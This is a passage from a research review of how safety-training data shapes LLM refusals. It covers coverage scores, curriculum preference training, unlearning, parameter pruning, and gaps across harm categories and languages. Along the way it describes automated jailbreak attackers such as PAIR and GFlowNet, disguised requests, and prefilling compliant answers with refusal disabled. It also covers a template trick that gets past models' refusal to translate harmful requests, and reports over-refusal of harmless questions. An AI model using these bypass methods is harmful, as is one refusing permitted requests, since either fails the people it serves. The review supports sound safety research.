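The researchers' own dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, had the most even spread and the lowest attack success rate, though the entropy figure is for TRIDENT-Core, the version without disguises. But among the other six datasets, higher entropy went with more successful attacks, the opposite of the prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.54. With only six datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so this isn't evidence that balance does harm, but entropy would not have identified the best of the six.

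Differences in the replies explain part of the mismatch between coverage scores and results. Four of the six datasets had no replies, so Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write them, while the other two kept their own. But the score doesn't predict the results even among those four, because the two with the highest entropy gave the best and the worst results.

The success of TRIDENT-Edge is also hard to attribute to its balance. The researchers disguised its requests in six ways, and they used two of the same ways to make the XSTest and AdvBench requests harder. Li and colleagues later trained models on 2,400 random examples from either TRIDENT-Edge or TRIDENT-Core, the version without disguises. With Llama, training on TRIDENT-Edge led to slightly fewer harmful answers than training on TRIDENT-Core (2.3% against 3.1%), but with Qwen it led to slightly more (5.1% against 4.2%).

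The best evidence in *TRIDENT* that a diversity score can matter is a more controlled experiment on wording. Wu and colleagues made two less varied versions of TRIDENT-Core. For one, a model rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary. For the other, they picked the requests with the highest Self-BLEU, those that shared the most phrases with others. All three datasets had 3,000 examples. On the same five tests, the attack success rate was about 13% after training on the original and 20% after training on either of the others. Picking similar requests probably narrowed the topics as well, but the rewriting was supposed to preserve each request's intent, so wording may have contributed. The researchers give no error ranges for these figures.

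No published study appears to correlate several coverage measures with how safely models handle harms missing from their training data. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) correlates several diversity measures with performance, but only for general instruction-following. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that taking general training data from several models instead of one helped preserve variety in wording, but the effect on safety was "less clear-cut".

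Some evidence on unfamiliar failures comes from guard models, which monitor conversations for bad behaviour by another model. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared one guard trained on six additional kinds of failure with six guards that split the same material, one kind each, and tested them on a seventh kind. The broad guard was consistently better at spotting scheming, but on other kinds it was no better or even worse. In one comparison on jailbreaks, it caught 44% of cases, while 46% triggered at least one of the six narrow guards. This comparison somewhat favours the narrow guards, because they had six chances to raise an alarm.

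### Categories with few training examples

A coverage score might still help predict where a model will fail, even if it can't predict the model's overall safety. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide unusually detailed evidence on this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, although they mainly studied the order in which a model sees its training data.

The data first needed cleaning. The cleaned dataset, PiKacHHU, keeps 10,931 of the 92,840 preference pairs in two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. In every pair kept, the preferred reply is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. In the original PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because the labels recorded only which reply was safer. In the original HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected replies were safe, often because the label penalised an unhelpful refusal.

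The researchers then trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, using versions from which other developers had removed the built-in safety behaviour. Standard direct preference optimization takes the pairs in random order. The new method starts with pairs the model finds easy. For each request, the untrained model writes an answer $\hat y$, and a program compares its embedding with those of the safe reply $y^+$ and the unsafe reply $y^-$:

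$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-}).$$

A high $m$ means the model already answers more like the safe reply. The program sorts the pairs from high to low $m$ and divides them into three stages. Within a stage, training begins with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones, with half available after a quarter of the steps. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the frozen copy that preference training uses for comparison.

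Across three outside benchmarks, the average harmful response rate was 23.5% after standard training and 9.9% after training with the new method. Both used the same data, so the difference came from how the models trained on them. Putting the pairs in order, without the stages or the growing pool, lowered the average only to about 19%.

Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label every training and test request by category. These are the harmful response rates, pooled across the three models:

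| Category | Share of training data | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
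| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The seven categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test requests. After standard training, the models answered 29.7% of requests in these categories harmfully, compared with 16.5% in the others. The new method reduced the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%.

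The new method made failures rarer everywhere, which matters a great deal to users, and it narrowed the gap in failure rates between thin and well-covered categories from 13.2 percentage points to 3.1. But the relative gap hardly changed. The failure rate in thin categories was 1.8 times the rate elsewhere under standard training and 1.7 times under the new method.

The pattern also doesn't show that thin coverage caused the failures. The child sexual abuse category had the fewest examples but no harmful answers, while the "other" category had more than a tenth of the data and the most harmful answers. Across all 12 categories, the rank correlation between training share and failure rate after standard training is only −0.20, but without those two it is −0.78. The correlation depends too heavily on two categories to be a good basis for prediction.

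Categories differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the number of examples. Almost any model can recognise a request for child abuse material as harmful. A request for a campaign leaflet or investment advice is much harder to classify, and plenty of people would see no harm in answering it. The cleaning may also have left few examples in such categories. It required one reply in each pair to be unsafe under a policy that covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment, and pairs about campaigning would often have failed that test. An unclear boundary between harmful and harmless requests could therefore produce both few training examples and many failures.

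Failure rates for each category before training would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives only overall rates. A stronger test would be to raise the share of malware examples from 2% to 10%, keep the dataset's total size fixed, and check whether failures on malware fell by more than failures on other harms.

The researchers also used a classifier two-sample test to check how far the test requests differed from the training data. The result is an AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random test request as more test-like than a random training request. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. The AUC was 0.503 for two halves of the training data and between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three benchmarks.

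This makes it unlikely that the models did well just because the tests resembled their training data. It doesn't show that the harms were new, because a classifier can separate requests by length or phrasing. The AUC also did not predict which benchmark would be hardest. AdvBench was the easiest to tell apart from the training data (AUC 0.998), yet it had the lowest average harmful response rate of the three benchmarks after standard training, at about 21%. SORRY-Bench, with an AUC of 0.978, had the highest rate, at 27%.

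### Training on one attacker's findings

Developers who measure coverage by red teaming can ask whether a wider range of discovered attacks makes better training data. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) collected attack prompts from several automated testers, paired each with the same refusal, and trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each tester's prompts. It then tried the other testers' attacks on each copy.

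Two of the testers, GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet, allow a fairly clean comparison. Stable-GFlowNet is a revision of GFlowNet meant to find more varied attacks, and both succeeded with more than 90% of their 1,024 prompts against the original model. After the model was trained on GFlowNet's prompts, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded, but only 0.03% of GFlowNet's attacks succeeded after it was trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. Training on the wider set of prompts protected against the narrower set much better than the reverse.

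The results depend a lot on how width is measured, as adding two other testers shows. The diversity score below is based on embeddings, and the groups are clusters of successful prompts that are sufficiently different from one another.

| Source of the training prompts | Diversity score | Number of groups | GFlowNet attacks that still worked | Stable-GFlowNet attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
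| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.80 | 75 | 19.9% | 56.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.79 | 33 | 64.1% | 83.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.48 | 134 | 0.03% | 0.75% |
| GFlowNet | 0.33 | 18 | 4.7% | 22.5% |

The two sets with the highest diversity scores gave the worst protection. The set that protected best had the most groups, a count that resembles the #Circles measure Xie and colleagues preferred. But the GFlowNet prompts had the fewest groups and still protected better than two of the other sets.

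Quantity again complicates the comparison, because Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successful prompts, while each version of GFlowNet had about 950. A model may learn less from a few varied successes than from many similar ones. Some results also varied a lot between runs, such as the 64.1% for Rainbow Teaming, which has a standard deviation of 29 points.

The test measures protection against attacks that testers developed for the original model. A tester that searched again after training would probably find new weaknesses, as Samvelyan and colleagues did. Every training example ends in the same refusal, so a developer using this method would need to check whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

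### Similarity to later training data

Two safety datasets can produce equally safe models that then respond differently to further training. Companies often train a finished model further for their own tasks, which can weaken its safety even when their data are harmless. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the original safety dataset affects how much of the model's safety remains.

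They started with a Llama-2-7B base model and a pool of 7,774 safety examples. For each task the models would later be trained on, they used a language model's internal representations to measure how similar each safety example was to the task's data. They trained models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, the same number of the least similar, or a random selection, and then trained each model on the task itself. Two of the tasks, Alpaca (general instructions) and SAMSum (summarising conversations), were harmless. The figures are harmful response rates.

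| Safety examples | Before later training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 at random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

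Models trained on the same number of safety examples were about equally safe at first, so an ordinary safety test would not have distinguished them. After further training on a later task, the models whose safety data was least similar to that task's data were usually safer. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that later training more easily overwrites safety behaviour learned from a narrow range of data close to the new task.

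Each difference in the table is small enough to doubt. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies a test of 300 requests. In a test that size, chance can move a score near 40% by five or six points. The random set of 1,000 also did worse than the most similar set after training on Alpaca, which doesn't fit the theory. The consistency across conditions is more persuasive. The researchers also used two deliberately damaging tasks and two methods of protecting the model during later training, which gives 24 comparisons between the most and least similar sets for this model, and the least similar set did better in 23.

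The largest gaps were about ten points. A 13B model trained on the 5,000 most similar examples ended at 80.3% after later training on SAMSum, compared with 70.0% for one trained on the least similar. On average, however, the larger models trained on dissimilar data were already safer before the later training, so durability explains only part of that gap.

A coverage score based on harmful requests doesn't measure durability, which also depends on the harmless data that somebody later uses to train the model. A company that trains models for its customers can examine that data first and could choose a starting model to suit it, but the developer of a model that anyone can download can't do either.

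Training the 7B model on all 7,774 examples gave better results after both harmless tasks than training it on any selection of 5,000. Mixing some safety examples into the later data helped more than either selecting examples or using the full set. With the 5,000 least similar examples, adding 3% safety data to Alpaca lowered the final harmful response rate from 39.7% to 17.3%. In that case, the selection also did better than the full set, which ended at 21.7%.

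## Whether safety training reaches harm types it left out

Even the smallest categories in Kumar and colleagues' data had some training examples. The dispute over small datasets is mainly about whether training can also make a model safer on harms that have no examples, such as self-harm when the examples are about burglary and fraud.

### A clean test

The simplest test is to leave the 100 self-harm examples out of the hypothetical set of 1,000 and compare the resulting model with one trained on the full set. Several things can make the comparison misleading.

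Some of the remaining 900 examples may be about self-harm under another label. For instance, a request for messages urging a classmate to starve herself might be filed under harassment. The researcher has to read all 900 to find and remove these examples too, and should then replace everything removed with new examples from the other nine categories. Otherwise, the model might be less safe only because it was trained on 850 examples instead of 1,000.

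The starting model matters even more, because a chat model that already refuses requests about self-harm will probably keep refusing them whatever the new dataset contains. The experiment therefore needs a model with no earlier safety training, which is hard to find. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined two Qwen2.5 models that had only been pretrained. They found refusals or warnings in 40% and 48% of the answers to harmful requests, even though the researchers had begun each answer with compliant words, presumably because the pretraining text included examples of refusals.

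Finally, the researcher should repeat the experiment for every category, because categories differ so much in difficulty. For each one, a simple measure of transfer is

$$T = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{out}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{in}}},$$

where $H_0$ is the harmful response rate in that category before safety training, $H_{\text{in}}$ is the rate after training on the full set, and $H_{\text{out}}$ is the rate after training on the set without the category. If the rates for self-harm are 70%, 10% and 25%, then $T$ is 45/60, or 75%, so the other categories supplied three quarters of the benefit. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so the test also needs a measure of over-refusal.

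Testing ten categories would require ten reduced sets and one full set, or 33 training runs with three runs per set. *STAR-1* reported a training time of 45 minutes for an 8B model on eight graphics cards, so all 33 runs would take about 25 hours. Even so, no published study appears to have run the whole test. The hard part is probably deciding which examples are closely related to the omitted category.

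### Privacy left out of an image dataset

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) ran an early, partial version of this test in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, using a model that accepts images as well as text. Their dataset, VLGuard, has 2,000 training images and covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Each harmful image, such as a hateful meme, comes with an instruction and a refusal that gives reasons. Each harmless image comes with one harmless instruction and one harmful one.

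The researchers drew one sample of 500 images from the whole dataset and another from a version without the privacy examples. They added 5,000 ordinary examples to each sample and trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model, on each mixture. Before training, this model had failed to refuse 72.6% of all the harmful images in the test set. After training without privacy examples, it refused every harmful privacy image.

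The test set has only 69 such images, so a perfect score is compatible with some failures in use. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 69 images the limit is about 4.3%, or one failure in 23. To lower it to 1%, the researchers would have needed 300 images without a failure. The limit applies only to images like the ones tested, which probably came mostly from a single collection of Flickr photographs.

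The experiment removed less than it seems to. VLGuard has 96 training images that are harmful for privacy reasons, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 24. The experiment compares including those 24 or so with including none, and covers only one category out of four.

The starting model also refused about 94% of plain harmful requests in a text-only test before any training on VLGuard. It may have had trouble with images because it didn't apply this behaviour to them. If so, a few hundred refusals involving images, on any topic, might have been enough to fix the problem.

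Zong and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so a model that refused everything would also have scored zero. Indiscriminate refusal probably doesn't fully explain the result, because after training on all 2,000 images and the ordinary examples, the model was as helpful as before with harmless images and instructions. However, it refused about a fifth of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 9% before training.

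### Text examples and images

The same paper reports a much less encouraging result on a different kind of gap. The researchers trained LLaVA on Bianchi and colleagues' text-only safety dataset, with the same 5,000 ordinary examples, and compared it with the version trained on VLGuard. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that each version failed to refuse.

| Test | No safety training | Text-only dataset | VLGuard |
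|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text requests | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful images | 72.6 | 56.6 | 0.2 |
| Harmless images with harmful instructions | 87.5 | 85.1 | 0.9 |
| Harmful requests drawn as pictures of text | 90.4 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

Training on text made the model refuse every plain text request but barely helped with the rest. Content could explain part of the difference, because VLGuard includes instructions that few text datasets would contain, such as a request for personal details about the people in a photograph. Content explains the last row less well, because those requests concern familiar topics such as hate speech and fraud, and the main change is that the model has to read them from a picture.

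For this model, leaving out images mattered far more than leaving out privacy. A developer who counted only harm categories would have noticed that privacy was missing, but not that images were.

### Privacy left out of a filter

A more recent experiment also leaves out privacy, but uses the harmful examples to build a filter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, deal with companies that train a safe model further on their own data, some of which may be harmful. They train one reference model on harmful exchanges and another on good examples of ordinary tasks, then score each token $y$ in the company's data by how much more probable the first model finds it:

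$$S(y) = \log P_{\text{harmful}}(y) - \log P_{\text{useful}}(y).$$

If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the useful one gives it 0.01, the score is $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. If both give it 0.2, the score is zero. The program discards the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and trains on the rest.

To test the filter on an unfamiliar harm, the researchers trained the harmful reference model without any privacy examples, then added harmful privacy exchanges to the company's data. The trained model answered 87.6% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI without the filter and 53.0% with it.

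This result doesn't confirm that a reference model trained on some categories can transfer to others, though Li and colleagues take it as confirmation. The figures are averages over all 11 HEx-PHI categories, of which privacy is one, so the average could have fallen this far even if the filter had missed every privacy example. The experiment also compares the filter with no filter, when the useful comparison is with a filter whose reference model was trained on privacy examples. Even perfect transfer would only show that a filter can recognise unfamiliar harm in a dataset, which is different from showing that a model would refuse to produce it.

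### A hundred requests and a hundred others

Other researchers have split the data by request, which is easier than removing a category. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 200 harmful HarmBench requests into 100 for training and 100 for testing. They compared ordinary supervised training on refusals with unlearning, which makes harmful replies less likely.

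The two approaches use the harmful reply to a request differently. Supervised training ignores it and raises the probability of the refusal. The researchers' own method, Safe Unlearning, adds the term

$$\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $r$ is the harmful reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start $r$ is 1 and the term is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It shrinks towards zero as the harmful reply becomes less probable, so the pressure eases once the reply has practically disappeared.

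A second form of unlearning, Circuit Breaker, changes the model's internal state on harmful replies until it points in a different direction from before. The training data for every version also included 1,000 ordinary conversations but no disguised requests. The table shows the percentage of the 100 unseen requests that drew a harmful answer. The figures for disguised requests are averages over ten handwritten disguises. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest's harmless questions.

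| | Mistral, plain | Mistral, disguised | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, plain | Llama, disguised | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 67 | 74.2 | 2.8 | 25 | 67.8 | 4.0 |
| Supervised training | 34 | 27.3 | 5.6 | 17 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 29.6 |
| Circuit Breaker | 0 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Both forms of unlearning worked extremely well on requests that were not in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues call this a ripple effect, in which a model that unlearns how to steal, for example, also unlearns how to make a bomb.

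The benefit of supervised training seems to have carried over quite well to new requests. Mistral's failures fell from 63% to 25% on the 100 requests it had seen in training, and from 67% to 34% on the 100 it hadn't. With so few requests, the gap between 25% and 34% could easily be chance. But the benefit was too small even on the requests in the training data, where Mistral still failed 25% of the time.

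The side effects of unlearning varied by method. Safe Unlearning raised Llama's over-refusal from 4.0% to 29.6%, while Circuit Breaker raised it only to 5.2% with almost the same protection, so the ripple effect can occur without that much over-refusal. However, Circuit Breaker more often produces gibberish where Safe Unlearning produces a refusal. Safe Unlearning also left harmless knowledge largely intact. When the researchers asked about related subjects, such as how cash machines guard against fraud, Llama gave useful answers 97% of the time.

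The experiment is weak evidence about missing categories, though, because a random split will usually leave every major category on both sides, even though HarmBench's makers tried to keep its requests distinct. The researchers' explanation shows why this overlap matters. One training request concerned a minor buying a handgun, and the harmful reply suggested a fake ID. One test request concerned smuggling a bomb through an airport, and the harmful reply also suggested a false ID. After unlearning, the probability of a word in that step fell from 0.15 to less than one in a million.

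Different crimes share steps like this, so the explanation is a reason to expect some transfer between categories too. But handguns probably overlap more with airport bombs than with, say, eating disorders.

### Training on harassment alone

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to a clean test so far in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained models on a single category and tested them on the others, which goes further than removing one category. They started with the pretrained Mistral 7B and taught it to follow ordinary instructions without any safety examples, so their source model was helpful but had no deliberate safety training.

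Every version then received 1,000 more examples, half of them ordinary and half about safety. The 500 safety examples covered many categories in the broad versions, but only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow ones. The researchers removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, and any illegal-act example that also involved misinformation, to keep weapons and misinformation as held-out categories.

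The researchers had a large model write the replies by answering each request, criticising its answer according to a short constitution and revising it. One request asked whether morning or night was better for robbing a convenience store, and the revised reply called the idea illegal and unwise. The researchers wrote four constitutions, based on the consequences of actions, on duties, on virtues and on subordination to humans. For each constitution, they trained one broad and two narrow models on the resulting replies.

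Under all four constitutions, the narrow models were significantly safer than the source model, both on HarmBench overall and on the categories removed from their training data. This is the best evidence that safety training can improve safety on harm types it left out, because the researchers kept the dataset size fixed, started from a suitable model, and checked for material closely related to the held-out category. A model trained only on harassment also had much less to generalize from than one trained on nine of the ten categories.

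Being safer than the source model is a weak test, however, since the source model had no safety training at all. A model could pass by going from 80% harmful answers to 60%, which would still make it too unsafe to release. Del Pinal and colleagues also left copyright requests out of the comparison because even the broad models handled them badly. Two training categories, with one held-out category for each, are a small sample of the possible combinations.

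The four constitutions ranked differently after broad training than after narrow training, so the replies that work best when the dataset covers the test categories may not carry over best to new categories. The researchers argue that developers should measure performance on new categories separately when they choose the principles behind the replies. This seems right, because developers can't know which requests their dataset will turn out to miss, but they can choose replies that have done well under narrow training.

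### A shared character or shared machinery

Del Pinal and colleagues explain the transfer by proposing that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining and that later training selects one. A character who refuses to help with harassment, and explains why, would probably refuse to help build a weapon too. Their results offer some support for this. Models trained on the consequentialist replies agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty, even when all their safety examples came from one category. They evidently picked up a moral outlook from replies about a narrow subject, much as the advice conversations in "Teaching Claude Why" affected behaviour in other situations.

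Orgad and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's parameters. They asked whether the parameters that help a model write malware also help it write hate speech. Their method, which they call B-TAP, gives each parameter $W$ a score

$$I = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful reply, the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. Setting the parameter to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$. Suppose a parameter is 0.5 and the slope of the loss is −0.2. The score is −0.1, so deleting the parameter would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful reply about 10% less probable. A negative score therefore marks a parameter that helps to produce harm.

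The researchers averaged these scores over 412 harmful replies and separately ranked parameters by how much they matter for 412 ordinary replies. They deleted the parameters that ranked high for harmful replies but not for ordinary ones. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion in their smallest main model. Harmfulness dropped sharply, while most other abilities suffered little.

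To test whether harm types share these parameters, the researchers ranked the parameters on one category, pruned the model using that ranking, and tested it on another category. They used five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. They also excluded requests that overlapped two categories. When pruning on malware and testing on privacy, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Before testing, they disabled the model's ability to refuse and started each answer with compliant words, so the results measure whether the model could still produce harmful output. In almost every pairing, pruning on one category substantially reduced harmful output in the other.

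The controls are convincing. Deleting random parameters of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Deleting the next group in the ranking lowered harmfulness less than deleting the top group. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge the same way, the model's other abilities declined too, so the method doesn't cleanly remove every ability it is applied to.

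Pruning shows that a model needs certain parameters to produce harm, but this doesn't establish that a small safety dataset works because all harms depend on the same parameters. Training on a safety dataset typically teaches the model to refuse rather than removing parameters, and Orgad and colleagues found that refusing and producing harm depend on largely separate parameters.

The second, more serious problem is that the shared machinery was much easier to isolate in models that had already had safety training. When only a small loss of factual accuracy was allowed, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the finished Llama-3.1-8B but by only 48% in its pretrained version. The researchers conclude that safety training gathers the parameters for harm into a compact set. If so, the sharing may result from training on many kinds of harm, and can't explain why a small dataset would reach new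 kinds of harm in a model with no safety training.

Results from successive versions of another model, OLMo-3-7B, suggest that the training method matters. With refusal disabled and a slightly larger loss of accuracy allowed, pruning reduced harmfulness by 39% in the version produced by supervised fine-tuning and by 94% in the version produced by preference training, which also uses examples of bad replies. This fits the ripple-effect experiment, in which making bad replies less probable protected much better than training on good ones. The stages of OLMo's training also used different data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer who expects gaps in a dataset has some reason to include bad replies as well as good ones.

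*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separates a model's internal representation of each harm category into a part shared with harm in general and a part specific to that category. The specific parts also influenced whether the model treated something as harmful and whether it refused, so the shared part can't fully explain safe behaviour. Strengthening a specific part usually strengthened the general signal in later layers too. Perhaps the model recognises different harms partly by separate routes that later join. If so, a dataset that omits a category could still train the shared later part of the route, but would leave that category's own earlier part untouched.

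### Harms that are harder to reach

Most of these tests involve harms that are easy to recognise, and transfer may be weaker for others. PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. In the ripple-effect study, it still succeeded on 26% of the unseen requests against Mistral after Safe Unlearning. The failures often involved what Zhang and colleagues call dispersed knowledge. For example, an article arguing that people with disabilities are a burden on the economy can use many different arguments, so a model that has unlearned one can still use another. Instructions for a pipe bomb, by contrast, contain much the same steps whoever writes them.

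This may be more of a problem for unlearning than for refusal training. To refuse to write a prejudiced article, a model only has to recognise what the user wants, however many ways there are to write it. The narrow models trained on illegal acts became safer on misinformation, which is one of the most dispersed harms. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on dispersed and concentrated harms using the same held-out categories.

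Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama on 16 risk categories from AIR-Bench, using an automated attack. This comes closer to testing for missing categories, because Zeng and colleagues' audit showed that HarmBench lacks most of AIR 2024's more detailed categories. Most failures in discrimination, hate and harm to children involved requests that contained nothing openly harmful, such as an instruction to sort people's profiles by nationality. Each category had only 15 requests, so by the rule of three, a category with no failures could still have a true failure rate of nearly 20%. The test is therefore better at revealing kinds of failure than at ranking categories.

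Other failures were in cases that one person might judge harmful and another might not. A chemical sprayer could be for a garden or an attack, and one company might accept a dating script for young adults that another would reject. Kumar and colleagues' models also did badly on political campaigning and professional advice, where what counts as harmful similarly depends on policy.

Transfer can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After Orgad and colleagues pruned the parameters for harmful replies, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. Two Qwen models answered most of the questions but often apologised first. Models learn to refuse some requests for financial advice and answer others, and an intervention whose effects spread across harm types can also affect the requests they would otherwise answer.

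More examples about burglary are unlikely to help with cases like these, because they don't show what a company allows in a dating script or an investment plan. The developer has to supply that information, preferably with examples of both what is allowed and what isn't. If there is room for only another hundred examples, examples of this kind would probably help more than one more category of obvious crime.

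## Gaps in wording, language, medium and situation

A developer who can add another hundred examples could also use them for crimes already in the dataset, but in forms it lacks. That would make sense if counting topics is the wrong way to measure coverage. A model that refuses to help with fraud when asked in English may comply when the same request comes in Swahili, in a picture or as part of a translation job. Two earlier results suggest that form matters. Bianchi and colleagues' model learned less from questions than from instructions about the same harms, and LLaVA learned to refuse typed requests but still answered similar ones drawn as pictures.

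### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer wants to cover 12 harm categories, ten languages, four types of task (writing, coding, translating and classifying), three media (typed text, images and speech) and two conversation lengths (a single message or a long exchange). Each of these five lists is an axis, and a request has one value on each. The number of combinations is

$$12 \times 10 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 2{,}880.$$

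A dataset of 1,000 examples can fill at most 35% of the combinations in this grid. If the developer drew the examples at random, some combinations would repeat and the share would be about 29%. The hypothetical team's 1,000 examples fill far fewer, because they are all single typed messages in English. If they all ask the model to write something, they fill ten of the 2,400 combinations in a ten-category version of the grid.

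Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. They often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value on one axis appears at least once with every value on every other axis. The two longest axes here, with 12 categories and 10 languages, make 120 pairs. Each example covers only one of these pairs, so the dataset needs at least 120 examples. A careful choice of 120 is also enough, because each category appears 10 times and each language 12 times, which leaves room to rotate through the values on the other three axes.

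| What must appear at least once | Lower limit on examples |
|---|---|
| Every single value | 12 |
| Every pair of values | 120 |
| Every combination of three values | 480 |
| Every combination of four values | 1,440 |
| Every full combination | 2,880 |

Pairwise coverage is enough if a model's failures never depend on more than two values at once. If $p$ is the chance of a harmful answer, this means that

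$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij},$$

where $b$ is a starting level, $a_i$ is the effect of the request's value on axis $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two values occurring together. But suppose a model fails only on self-harm, in Hausa, in a long conversation. A pairwise set could contain a single Hausa message about self-harm, a long English conversation about self-harm and a long Hausa conversation about fraud. Every pair would be there, and the combination that matters would be missing.

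Training also needs more examples of each pair of category and language than testing does. A faulty program usually fails every time it runs with the same settings, so one test can find the fault. One training example may be far too little to change a model's behaviour, and even 1,000 examples would provide only about eight for each pair.

Defenders of small datasets can reply that this arithmetic assumes nothing a model learns from one form carries over to another. If a model that learns to refuse in English also refuses in Swahili, language can be left out of the multiplication. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, and the answer differs between axes.

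### Languages

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined the public safety data available in Hausa, Swahili and French. They judged each language's part of a dataset separately, because a dataset described as covering 14 languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them. This gave them 25 parts to check, from 21 resources. They looked at whether anyone had written or collected material in the language itself for each of six types of harm.

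| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | No data | Translated and adapted | Yes |
| Extremism | No data | Partly | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Translated and adapted | Yes |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Yes | Translated |

Together, these datasets don't achieve even pairwise coverage, because none of them covers self-harm in Hausa. Language size alone doesn't explain the gaps. Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers studied an election, while French has none.

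Existing data can be worse than its description. One project put Hausa and Swahili through the same translation process and scored the results. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.3, but it also released Hausa ones that scored 66.4, below its own threshold of 70. Another project described 986 Hausa prompts but released only 300. A Swahili collection of 101,014 posts turned out to be a merger of three older collections.

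Many of these resources are labelled social media posts or test prompts, so they would need replies before a developer could use them as a safety dataset. The review gives stronger evidence that data is missing than that the missing data makes models unsafe. It cites a 2023 test in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of Swahili attacks, and a 2026 repeat in which single-message attacks had largely stopped working. Long conversations in low-resource languages, those with little text online, still drew harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time. Onuoha and colleagues link these failures to the shortage of conversational data in such languages. That is plausible, but without a matching figure for English it is hard to separate the effect of the language from that of the conversation's length.

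Neuwinger and colleagues provided direct evidence on training in October 2026. To get around models' refusal to translate harmful requests, they first removed the harmful words. A request to make a particular drug at home becomes the template "How can I make [substance] at home?", which a model will usually translate. A program then fills the gap in the translation with a drug for a harmful example, or with something like soap for a harmless one. It can also insert local groups, events or institutions.

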